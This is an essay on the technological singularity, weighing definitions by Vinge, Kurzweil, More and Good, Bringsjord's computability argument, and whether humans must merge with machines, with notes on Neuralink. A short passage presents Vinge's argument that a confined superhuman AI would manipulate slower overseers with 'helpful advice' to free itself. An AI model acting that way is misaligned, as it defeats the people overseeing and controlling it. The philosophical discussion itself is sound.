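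Chen takes a reason to expect an early slowdown from Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. They treat intelligence as many elementary processes and measure how far machines fall short on each. They argue that overall progress slows because researchers keep discovering processes that nobody has begun to work on, and each one needs its own research and interacts with the others. This is a proper forecast, but it depends on each ability needing separate work. Large language models have gained many abilities at once from the same training, which counts against that assumption.

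Economic data offer Chen more support. In a comment on More's *The Non-Singular Singularity* (2025), a reader pointed out that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. That is a fall from about 2.1% a year to 1.7%. Someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that there has been no trend towards faster economic growth, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, more like a phase change than a smooth exponential. The productivity figures don't count against that forecast, but if the singularity will be a break with the past, past acceleration is little reason to expect it.

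### How rough can a definition be?

Chen adds that if the word is nonsense, claims about the singularity cannot be falsified and are therefore pseudoscience by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard. But Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to separate science from everything else, not as a test of whether a sentence makes sense. "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet made of gold" is easy to understand, yet no search we could complete would prove it false.

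A rough definition is useful if some cases clearly meet it and others clearly don't. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but none of them dates it to the year 800. Thorstad describes the singularity as a discontinuity in history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. "Largely" is vague, but a world in which AI makes no decisions about human affairs has clearly not passed such a point, and a world in which AI systems run the economy and the armed forces clearly has. Thorstad argues that such a singularity is unlikely, which he could hardly do without some idea of what it would be.

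### Three definitions and how to check them

More offered three definitions of "singularity" in his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil because he thought people were using the word for different things. The definitions differ in how easily anyone could tell that a singularity had happened.

One meaning is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which "we can no longer say anything useful about the future". We could test for one by having forecasters record what they expect in one, five and twenty years, then comparing their results with random guesses. The horizon lies where the forecasts stop beating the guesses. A singularity in this sense will have happened if forecasts made beforehand turn out to be worthless for everything after a particular date. According to More, some people expect a fixed date, while others expect a horizon that moves as time passes.

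Another of his definitions is the AI-Singularity, which he associates with Moravec. In this scenario, superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and takes over technological progress, and humans have no guaranteed place in the future. This definition is the easiest of the three to check. If every human researcher stopped work and progress continued at the same speed, AI would have taken over that progress. This singularity would not have happened if human-level AI arrived and nothing smarter followed for several decades.

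More himself expects a surge, a historically brief passage from the human condition to a posthuman one, in which people no longer age, are superintelligent and can reshape their own bodies and emotions. He allows that people may go through it in stages and at different times, and he thinks an end to ageing will probably come before superintelligence. This makes the start and finish hard to date, because it is unclear how many people would have to stop ageing before the surge had begun. More still expects it no earlier than 2020, probably no later than 2100, and most likely around the middle of the century. He will have been wrong if everyone still ages and dies in 2100 much as they do now.

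Each of the three senses of "singularity" means something, but they refer to different events. AI could take over research while people go on ageing, and ageing might end without surprising any forecaster.

### Have we already had several?

A definition of "singularity" may also be too broad. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technology will change so fast and with such deep effects that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Pigliucci (2011) replies in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that we have already been through several singularities by this standard. Farming, printing and electric power are obvious candidates.

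Vinge met a similar response at an AI conference in 1982. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, part of an online discussion, Vinge (1998) recalled that someone in the audience thought his scenario of networks and their users waking up together had happened centuries ago.

The objection works against Kurzweil's wording, because "so rapid" and "so deep" set no threshold. But a definition that fits several events is too broad, not meaningless, and this one still excludes most centuries of human history. Kurzweil can also narrow it by pointing to the billionfold leap in intelligence he predicts for 2045, which no past revolution comes close to matching. That figure needs a unit of intelligence, however, and Pigliucci's complaint about Kurzweil's units is stronger. For instance, Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts is doubling every decade, but nobody could check this without a rule for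 counting paradigm shifts.

The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, accepts the earlier cases. According to Chen, Hanson uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and his past examples include the appearance of brains, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Chen compares this with Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that a word means whatever he chooses. The comparison is unfair because Hanson states his definition and keeps to it, whereas Humpty Dumpty used "glory" to mean a knockdown argument without telling Alice first.

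Pigliucci himself seems to think a singularity would be easy to recognize. Kurzweil expects our singularity to "awaken" the universe eventually, and Pigliucci ends by asking why, in a universe this old, one on another planet has not already done so. The question makes sense only if such an event would look very different from the Industrial Revolution.

### Predicting the unpredictable

The prediction horizon seems to lead to a paradox. Suppose someone believes both of these:

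1. Nobody can predict anything about life after the singularity.
2. After the singularity, people will live for as long as they want.

These two claims do not contradict each other, since a wild guess can turn out to be true. But nobody can reasonably assert both, because anyone who believes the first has no grounds for the second, just as someone who has no idea what the weather is like has no grounds for saying that it is raining.

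Vinge helped create this problem in 1993, when he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to examine the idea closely, because conversations about it tended to wander. In his own comments, he begged Vinge to disavow the idea of a wall. He pointed out that Vinge admitted he enjoyed thinking about what would come after the singularity, and that some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to analyse it.

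Others in the discussion argued that the wall could not be completely opaque. The physicist Michael Nielsen said that predicting something requires only considering some outcomes more likely than others, not being certain. The laws of physics let us do that even for a world run by superintelligent machines. If we are right about relativity, for example, those machines still could not send signals faster than light. Nick Bostrom thought we could also learn something about the future from the values people give the first superintelligence, because it could make the world conform to them. He added that if the future were unknowable, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we could not foresee the effects of anything we did.

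A more limited kind of unpredictability raises no paradox. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* takes it from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who described a rock balanced on a mountainside between two valleys. The slightest push decides which way the rock falls, so nobody can predict which valley it will end up in. But we know it will be one of the two, and we can describe both. A forecaster could likewise say that superintelligence will lead either to great abundance or to human extinction, without knowing which.

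Vinge conceded the main point. In a reply that Hanson (1998) quotes, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also said that he liked speculation about the posthuman world. This removes the paradox, because what is less understandable may still be partly predictable. Hanson was still disappointed by the reply. In a message that Lorrey (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That fair summary is vague about what the changes will be but reasonably definite about when they will come, as long as we can recognise a superhuman.

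### A horizon that moves

Kurzweil answers the paradox differently. He says a wall would require infinite change, which he does not expect. In a surge, he says, people will enhance their minds through an intimate connection with technology, so their capacity to understand change will grow along with it. He suggests that someone will be able to follow what is happening at every moment, though that someone may be a superintelligence.

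This answer switches from predicting events to understanding them. Seismologists understand earthquakes fairly well after they happen, but cannot predict when the next one will come. An enhanced person might likewise understand every new invention on the day it appeared and still be unable to predict the next week's. To show that the horizon keeps moving away, Kurzweil would have to argue that enhanced minds will forecast better, and that their forecasting will keep up with the complexity they add to the world.

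If he is right about that, it is unclear whether the word "singularity" still names any event. Michael Lorrey, whom den Otter (1998) quotes from the same discussion, drew the natural conclusion that the singularity is always in the future and nobody will ever reach it.

Lorrey's conclusion does not always follow. More suggests that the horizon may become fewer years away even as its date moves later. Suppose that in 2026 we can see 20 years ahead, to 2046, and that we lose 0.8 of a year of foresight every year. In 2036 we can see 12 years ahead, to 2048, and in 2046 only four, to 2050. The horizon keeps moving later, but our foresight runs out in 2051, which is a definite date. Now suppose instead that our foresight halves every 20 years. In 2046 we can see ten years ahead, to 2056, and in 2066 five years ahead, to 2071. The horizon again keeps moving later, but our foresight never reaches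 zero, so Lorrey is right. Whether a moving horizon leaves a definite event therefore depends on how quickly foresight shrinks, which Kurzweil does not specify.

The date also depends on whose horizon is meant. People who refuse every enhancement would eventually be unable to follow events, even if their enhanced neighbours could always follow them. This is definite enough, but it means the singularity happens to different people at different times. To get one date for everyone, Kurzweil needs another criterion, such as his billionfold increase in machine intelligence.

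### Bringsjord's theorem

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has called belief in the singularity "logically brittle". In Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he goes further and calls the singularity "a mathematical impossibility". Unlike Chen, he thinks the idea is clear enough to refute.

His argument concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. They can run any program that an ordinary computer can, but there are problems that none of them can solve. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Theorists have defined stronger, hypothetical machines that could solve this problem. But an ordinary program can't write instructions for solving it that another ordinary computer could follow. Writing the instructions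 and then following them would amount to one longer program that solves the problem, which is impossible. So no program can give its successors the power of these stronger machines.

Bringsjord concludes that machines can design faster machines, but not machines that are more intelligent in kind. He thinks speed has little to do with intelligence. We don't judge Aristotle by how quickly he invented logic, for example, or prefer Picasso to Rembrandt because Picasso painted faster.

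Chalmers replied to the earlier version of this argument in 2012. His most important point is that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If human minds are Turing-level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. This reply seems decisive. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop can compute everything that the largest supercomputer can, so the two are equal if we compare only their computational class. But intelligence, as people usually use the word, is largely the ability to do things with limited time and memory, and the theorem sets no useful limit on that. Speed also matters more than Bringsjord's examples suggest, because Aristotle could not have developed his logic if the work had taken him ten thousand years.

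The theorem also covers only machines that work with their own programs and digital signals. Chalmers points out that if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, a robot might find them and build something that uses them.

Bringsjord's second argument is that human minds exceed Turing machines, so AI can never catch up with us. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, he complains that it is too coarse to say that intelligence consists in processing information. In the 2022 interview, he points out that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, whereas an algorithm has to be finite. But the mathematicians' proofs are finite too. Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers fits on a page, and a computer can check every line. Bringsjord also challenged believers to produce an AI that contributes to mathematics, and AI systems have since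 done so. Chalmers adds that if our minds do exceed Turing machines through some natural process, engineers might use the same process in an artificial system.

Bringsjord and two colleagues have also argued, more modestly, that nobody can be certain that AI will reach the human level, because it is consistent to suppose that humans exceed Turing machines and that AI does not. That is true, but Chalmers never claimed to be certain.

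### Should we drop the word?

Chen recommends that researchers stop looking for the right definition of the singularity and work on real problems instead. He accepts that machines may one day exceed human intelligence, and that we can plan for the effects of AI without using the word. But his trilemma does not show that the concept is useless. Weak evidence for a singularity would be a reason to doubt that one is coming, but we need the concept to express that doubt. Similarly, astronomers needed the idea of a canal to conclude that there were none on Mars.

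The proposal is more convincing as advice about writing. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom supposed that progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the future stayed fairly predictable. He asked whether we should then say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. The simplest way to settle it is to name the particular event, as More now does by using separate labels for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He asks whether we could keep accelerating change while avoiding the other two, a question no one could ask if "singularity" had to stand for all three.

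## Does a singularity require humans and machines to merge?

The merging objection begins with the claim that a singularity requires humans and computers to merge. We can test this claim once we name a particular event, as More recommends. If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, the claim is false, because machines could produce one while people stayed as they are.

### An explosion that leaves people unchanged

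Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than us at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better still, until they left human intelligence far behind. No step of this argument involves a change in humans. The conclusion even counts against a merger, since the machines could hardly leave people far behind if people had become part of them.

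Good also treats humans and machines as separate in his other remarks. Vinge quotes Good's proviso, which many later writers leave out, that the first ultraintelligent machine is our last necessary invention only if it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. In his abstract, Good predicted that people would probably build the machine in their own image, using artificial neural circuits and a theory of how the brain works, but copying the brain's design would not merge people with the machine.

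The only merger described in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) is between two machines. Good thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which might lead to world government. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He saw specially bred men and women as the main hope for an explosion in science only if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, and he thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. People bred for genius would in any case still be entirely biological.

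Chalmers's premises do not mention a merger either. He does describe a human-based route to superhuman intelligence, in which engineers enhance people or copy their brains into computers. He prefers this route because the resulting minds would probably share our basic values. But he thinks it entirely possible that research on non-human AI will succeed first, and that deterring all such research is unrealistic.

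One consistent story of an explosion without a merger refutes the claim that an explosion *must* involve a merger. A critic can still defend the weaker claim that no explosion will in fact happen without one.

### Do machines need our help?

Perhaps machines alone will reach a limit that only a mind that is part human and part machine can pass. Good gave this idea some support in 1965, when he credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with imagination. An editor's note to his 1962 essay suggests that in some very difficult fields, human scientists might find clues in experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

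To illustrate how merged minds might drive progress, Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster because their brains are mostly nonbiological. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use some of it to make themselves even more intelligent. But nothing in the example depends on the part of their brains that is still biological, so the arithmetic would be the same if all 1,000 scientists were computer programs.

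Machines have already surpassed people in some fields without merging with them. Kurzweil recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil writes that scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2022, and that the AI system AlphaFold 2 then predicted the shapes of more than 200 million.

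Neither result amounts to an explosion, because a machine that excels at chess or at protein shapes does not surpass people in every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires. But neither required connecting a brain to a computer. Someone who believes in a ceiling might answer that people designed both systems and that machines may always need such help. Even then, people could work with machines as colleagues, as an anaesthetist works with a surgeon, without merging with them.

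### The event, a route or a remedy

Even if an explosion does not need a merger, many people who predict a singularity talk about merging. They give it three roles, and the objection affects each differently.

Kurzweil includes merging in his definition of the Singularity. He calls it the "culmination of the merger" between our biology and our technology, and expects no distinction between human and machine after it. Smith quotes two more of his definitions. The first, from 2005, is an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through merging with its nonbiological form. The second, from 2024, centers on our minds expanding "millions-fold". Both definitions require a change in human intelligence, so brilliant machines would not satisfy either one if people stayed the same.

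Kurzweil applies this consistently. In his exchange with More, he predicted that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as well as a human. He said this would not be the Singularity, because it would not immediately change human identity deeply enough. The first line of the objection is therefore true by his definition. If the other lines are also true, the Singularity he predicts cannot happen.

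Machines could surpass human intelligence even if humans could never merge with them, so Kurzweil would still have an event that others call a singularity. In his summary of the 2024 book, he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and immediately surpass it, that tiny robots will connect our brains to computers in the late 2030s, and that the Singularity will arrive by 2045. So he expects machines to be ahead of people for most of a decade before anyone can merge with them, and for 16 years before the Singularity. In *Reinventing humanity*, he also describes the merger as "coupled with" an explosion in machine intelligence, which implies that the two are separate.

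Vinge and More treat merging as one of several routes to a singularity. Ruling it out makes a singularity less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the other routes are. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a singularity through merging, 40% to one through separate machines, and 20% to none at all. If merging is impossible, the chance of a singularity drops from 80% to 67%, because separate machines account for 40 of the remaining 60 percentage points. If the original figures were 60%, 10% and 30%, the chance would drop from 70% to 25%.

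In 2002, More was probably closer to the second case. He granted that a single runaway AI might become superintelligent, but thought superintelligence was more likely to emerge from networks of computers and their users, or from increasingly intimate interfaces between them. The objection would have considerably reduced his confidence. It should reduce a forecaster's confidence less today, since the most impressive recent results have come from AI systems separate from humans.

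Others see merging as a way to avoid being overtaken by AI. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) describes the view that people need to enhance their brains with AI to keep up with it, so that they do not lose their jobs to it or fall victim to a hostile superintelligence. She names Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, among those who talk of such enhancement. Schneider is wary because she doubts that someone who kept adding chips would remain the same person.

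OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues for such a remedy in *The Merge* (2017). He claims that superhuman AI is coming unless we destroy ourselves first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thinks it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, we will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

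This argument makes sense only if a singularity can happen without a merger. Altman allows for this in his opening sentence, where he asks when humans and machines will merge or, if they do not, when AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass us.

The argument for merging has two weak points. First, AI will compete with us for dominance only if it wants dominance, and its makers might be able to build it without that desire. Second, belonging to one species doesn't put people on the same side, as every war shows. Vinge had hoped that improving humans would be safer than building AI, but he came to doubt it. He wrote that evolution has taught us to see competition as deadly, and that enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite". He thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder.

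Altman also uses "merge" very loosely. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel, and he would count it as a merge if we all became close friends with a chatbot. In that sense, any singularity would quite likely involve a merger. But the second line of the objection would then be false, because becoming friends with a chatbot doesn't turn a person into a machine.

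The remedy still has supporters. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster. Altman has since turned to brain-computer interfaces with a company called Merge Labs, which was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*. Investors evidently expect the company to have a marketable product, but that is poor evidence that an implant would let anyone keep pace with a superintelligence.

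If the merging objection is right, AI would still overtake us, and we could not keep up by joining it. Refuting Altman on merging therefore does not show that we are safe. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues instead that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the extinction of our species. That is a reason to fear a merger, but it is relevant only if a merger is possible.

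### Four places for humans

Chalmers asks what would become of us in a world that already contained superhuman AI. He sees four options:

- **Extinction:** there are no humans left.
- **Isolation:** humans survive but have little or no contact with the AI systems. One group or both might live in a virtual world.
- **Inferiority:** humans share a world with the AI systems as their inferiors.
- **Integration:** humans become superintelligent themselves.

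He favours integration, and argues for it mainly by criticising the other options. Extinction is obviously bad for us. Isolation would cut us off from progress elsewhere, like a country that closes its borders to foreign ideas. Inferiority might be bearable if the machines cared about our happiness above everything else, but he thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of our lives. It may also be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do.

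Vinge's argument against trying to confine a superhuman AI shows why speed matters. He asks us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. A year of our thinking would take about 32 seconds of their time. He argues that over several of our years, we would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set us free.

Chalmers may be too quick to assume that less intelligent beings would have lower standing. Presidents and ministers routinely give orders to people who know far more than they do. Good's docile machine would be an adviser like these experts, and Vinge himself imagined unenhanced people who at least appeared to be the masters of "godlike slaves". But a minister can usually follow an expert's explanation and has time to ask for a second opinion, which would not be true of someone who thinks a million times more slowly than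 the adviser.

Three of Chalmers's four options involve no merger. He prefers the fourth, integration, because it would be better for us, not because a singularity requires it. He allows that integration might be how we create superhuman AI, or that it might come afterwards, perhaps because the machines value our enhancement. If the merging objection is right, it rules out only the option he prefers. It is then an argument that a singularity would go badly for us, not that there won't be one.

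### What happens to "us"?

The critic's best reply is to challenge what the singularity promises humans instead of the event itself. Kurzweil writes about the Singularity in the first person plural: "We will gain power over our fates," he says, and be able to live as long as we want. Vinge asked what we would wish for if we could tailor the singularity, and his first answer was that humans should become their own successors. Good's intelligence explosion includes none of this. Hutter distinguishes the superintelligent participants in an explosion from the ordinary humans who observe it, and without a merger all of us would be observers.

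So the critic can replace the first premise with the claim that humans and computers must merge if *we* are to transcend our limits in a singularity. Together with the other premises, this implies that we will not transcend them. The revised objection no longer challenges Good's argument, but it does challenge the hope of transcending our limits, which draws many people to the subject.

Even the new line is too strong, because some of what Kurzweil promises requires only better medicine. He thinks scientific progress already gives people who look after their health up to four months of life expectancy back each year. He expects them to start gaining more than a year for every year they live between 2029 and 2035, thanks to treatments that AI helps design. These dates may well be too early. But a patient who takes a computer-designed pill has not merged with a computer, and most people would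 count an end to ageing as transcending a limit.

The critic's case is stronger for intelligence. Biologists might make people cleverer without any machinery, as in Vinge's fourth route, but they could not do much about speed. Kurzweil notes that signals in a mammal's brain travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a machine can approach the speed of light, three million times faster. Chalmers concludes that we would probably have to give up our biological core entirely to match nonbiological systems. The most defensible version of the first line is therefore that we must merge with the machines to *equal* them.

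A critic who relies on this version needs strong support for the remaining lines. In the happier versions of the AI-Singularity that More describes, superintelligent machines come first and then raise humans to their level by uploading them. The critic has to show that even these machines could not do this. Pointing out that nobody today knows how is not enough, because the machines would be far more capable than anyone alive today.

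## What does merging mean, and are there only two ways to do it?

According to the second line of the merging objection, humans and machines can merge only if humans become machines or machines become human. Many ordinary mergers involve no such change. When a fungus and an alga grow together as a lichen, neither turns into the other. The critic therefore has to show that humans and machines, unlike fungi and algae, have no third way to merge.

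### Five possible outcomes

Suppose A and B are separate things, and they merge. Does A still exist afterwards? Does B? If both questions have definite answers, there are four possible outcomes, and a fifth covers the cases where they don't:

- A absorbs B, as when a company takes over a rival and dissolves it.
- B absorbs A.
- Both end and something new begins. England and Scotland ceased to be separate kingdoms in 1707, and Great Britain began.
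- Both last as parts of a larger whole, like the fungus and the alga.
- There is no fact about where one stops and the other starts, or about which of them is still there, as when two clouds drift together.

A sixth outcome, in which the human and the machine both survive by becoming one and the same thing, is contradictory if taken literally. If the human and the machine are each identical to the result, they are identical to each other, but before the merger they were two things. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to say that things can be identical at one time and distinct at another, which few philosophers accept. People in Silicon Valley sometimes talk as if merging meant this. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, explains their term as the moment when flesh and machine "become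 one". A believer in merging can easily give up the literal claim and choose one of the five outcomes instead.

Most of those outcomes fall outside the critic's two-way choice. If a person absorbs a machine, the person is still human, and the machine becomes part of a human without becoming human, just as a brick can become part of a house without becoming a house. Likewise, if a machine absorbed a person who survived as one of its components, that person would still be human. The critic's first option, a human who becomes a machine and survives, is an extreme case of absorption, in which someone takes in artificial parts until nothing else is left.

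So the second line is false as it stands, but each alternative raises a problem for the defender. A human who absorbs a machine still ages and still has slow neurons. A human whom a machine absorbs may have no say in what the machine does. If both cease to exist, nobody is left to enjoy the result. If both survive as parts of a whole, the whole may be brilliant while the human part is no cleverer than before, just as a mediocre chess player who consults a computer is still a mediocre player on a very strong team. And if there is no fact about who survives, the question "Will I be there?", asked before the operation, has no answer.

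Populations can also merge without any individual merging. The Normans and the English became one people some generations after 1066, through marriage, law and language, without any individual Norman having to become English. Humans and machines could similarly become a single civilisation while each member remained entirely human or entirely machine, since what is true of a group need not be true of its members. This is the easiest kind of merger to believe in, but individuals gain the least from it, because merging civilisations does not by itself make anyone live longer or think faster.

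In *Bodioid*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reject the two-way choice for a different reason. They argue that "human is machine" and "machine is human" both treat people and machines as separate poles, when people and their tools have always shaped each other. They trace this from hand tools, which people control, through factory machines, which turned workers into attendants, to implants inside the body, and they expect the boundary to fade. The history is plausible, but two things can shape each other and remain distinct, as a river and its banks do.

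The critic can repair the second line by borrowing from the amended first line, which says that we must merge with the machines to *equal* them. There may be many ways to merge, but only becoming machines ourselves would make us their equals. This version depends on how much the weaker kinds of merger can do, so it is no longer a matter of logic.

### From a hammer to a group mind

The table applies the list to six cases, starting with the least intimate.

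| Case | Likeliest outcome | Does anyone change kind? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hammer | No merger: two things work together | No | Very little |
| Otto's notebook (described below) | The human absorbs the notebook, or there is no merger | No | Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind |
| Cochlear implant | The human absorbs the device | No | Whether the device is part of the body or only inside it |
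| Two-way brain-computer interface | The human absorbs the device, or both last as parts of a whole | No | Whether the machine's contributions are the person's own thoughts |
| Replacing the whole brain with artificial parts | The human becomes largely a machine, or ends and something new begins | Yes, if the person survives | Whether the person survives |
| Group mind | All the members last as parts of a whole, or they end and a new mind begins | No, if the members last | Whether the group has a mind of its own |

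Only replacing the whole brain clearly fits the critic's two-way choice. A group mind does not clearly fit, because its members could all stay as they are. For example, the employees of an aircraft company together know how to build an airliner, though none of them knows how to do it alone.

Otto comes from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A woman called Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so he also believed it before he looked, and part of his mind is outside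 his body. They don't think this holds for everything a person writes down. They count Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what he reads in it, and wrote the information down because he accepted it at the time.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one. A caravan hitched to a car goes everywhere the car goes, but it is not part of the car. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the notebook not only goes where Otto goes but also does the job that defines a stored belief. The two sides disagree about whether doing that job is enough to make the notebook part of Otto's mind.

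A defender of merging who sides with Clark and Chalmers can say that humans can merge with machines without becoming a different kind of thing. But if Otto has merged with his notebook, people have been merging with technology since they invented writing, so merging can't be what will make the singularity different. The notebook also doesn't make Otto more intelligent than Inga.

A cochlear implant is a clearer case, because part of it is inside the body and stimulates a nerve directly. A processor behind the ear turns sound into electrical signals, which electrodes in the inner ear deliver to the auditory nerve. Hundreds of thousands of people hear this way, and nobody thinks they have stopped being human or that their implants have become human.

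Future devices may make the boundary harder to find. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent Neuralink received in November for an interface made partly of living neurons. Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would then read the new cells, and light would send signals to them. After a year, a surgeon might be unable to find the boundary between the patient and the device. That would be a true case of the fifth outcome, but a harmless one. Nobody can say exactly which molecule of a digested meal is the first to become part of the person who ate it, and the person's survival does not depend on the answer.

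Existing categories of enhancement are awkward because some devices fit more than one. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) sort enhancements into six kinds: brain implants that use AI, drugs, external devices that aid thinking, biological changes, conventional methods such as education, and uploading. They list brain-computer interfaces among the external devices, beside diaries and phones. But Neuralink's device has threads in the brain and software on a computer, so it belongs with both the brain implants and the external devices.

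### What counts as human, and what counts as a machine?

Each half of the phrase "human machine" has at least three senses. A human may be an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, a person who can think and reflect on their own life, or an heir of human culture. A machine may be an artefact, meaning something that someone made for a purpose. It may be a mechanism, a system that does what it does because its parts follow physical laws. Or it may be a computer, which carries out programs. This gives nine possible meanings:

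| | Artefact | Mechanism | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organism** | Contradictory only if artefacts are lifeless by definition | Consistent, and most biologists think it true | Consistent; people dispute whether brains compute |
| **Person** | Consistent; people dispute whether we could build one | Consistent; believers in souls deny it | Consistent but disputed |
| **Heir of culture** | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, and arguably true of AI trained on human writing |

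Only the first cell contains a contradiction, and it depends on how "artefact" is defined. If an artefact must be lifeless, nothing can be both an artefact and a living organism. The contradiction disappears if "artefact" only means something made for a purpose, because biologists already engineer living bacteria to produce insulin. Even the stricter definition does not rule out a merger. Tooth enamel and hair contain no living cells, yet they are parts of living people, and a metal electrode could be one too.

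Some defenders reply that the objection is confused because humans already are machines. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued this in *Man a Machine* (1747), and many scientists today would agree that the body and brain are physical mechanisms. If so, nobody has to become a machine, and the critic's third line is false.

This reply works only if "machine" means a mechanism, and then it establishes very little. In that sense, animals and simple devices like mousetraps are machines too, and being one has not made anyone superintelligent. The critic doubts that an evolved, biological machine can turn into the kind engineers build out of silicon, and the mechanist needs a further argument to show that it can. But the reply does show that a critic can't establish the third line simply by repeating, as Larson does, that people are not machines. The critic has to say which kind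 of machine they mean and why a human being could not become one.

Many believers in merging go further and compare the mind to a computer program. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place or date, whereas a mind exists at a time and causes things to happen. A mechanist can accept this, because the same distinction holds between a program and the computer that runs it. A laptop is a physical object that runs programs, and a person might be one too.

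Kurzweil relies on the cultural sense of "human". In the dialogue between More and Kurzweil, he objects when More speaks of "the remaining human future". Kurzweil would rather call the period after the Singularity "post biological" than "post human". He thinks we can properly consider it still human because its intelligence will come from human designs and from studying how the human brain works, and he wants it to keep our better values. He also worries that More's phrase will make people think they are about to lose something profound. (Earlier in the same exchange, Kurzweil himself predicted a "posthumanist period", so the preference seems to be partly a matter of public relations.)

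Kurzweil's usage is consistent, but origin alone doesn't make something human, since a thermostat also comes from human designs. His case therefore depends mostly on shared values, which he admits we must strive for and can't take for granted. Having heirs also doesn't mean surviving, because heirs are usually the people left after we die. A critic who reads "human" as "organism" and a defender who reads it as "heir" can therefore both be right about a future in which our culture continues but none of us survives.

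### How far have interfaces come?

A two-way brain-computer interface is the most ambitious merger in the table that does not require anyone to become a different kind of being, so it is the best test of what such mergers can do. Today's devices mostly carry signals in one direction, from the brain to a computer.

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In the operation, which Vance describes and which took place in January 2024, a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh intends to move a cursor, the implant picks up the activity of nearby neurons and sends it wirelessly to a computer, which moves the cursor for him. The implant has changed how he controls a computer, but he still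 reads a chatbot's answer on a screen like everyone else, so Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is an exaggeration.

Neuralink's brain implant is still experimental. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 people in the company's trials in January, and by November there were more than 30. As Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that regulators use to decide whether to approve a device. Neuralink calls it the first in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface.

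Engineers measure how well people control a cursor in bits per second. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Someone who does this once a second achieves ten bits per second, and mistakes lower the score. In 2017, three patients in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, reports that Neuralink's best figure is now 11.32, but warns that laboratories set different tasks. Able-bodied people using a mouse usually manage 8 to 10.

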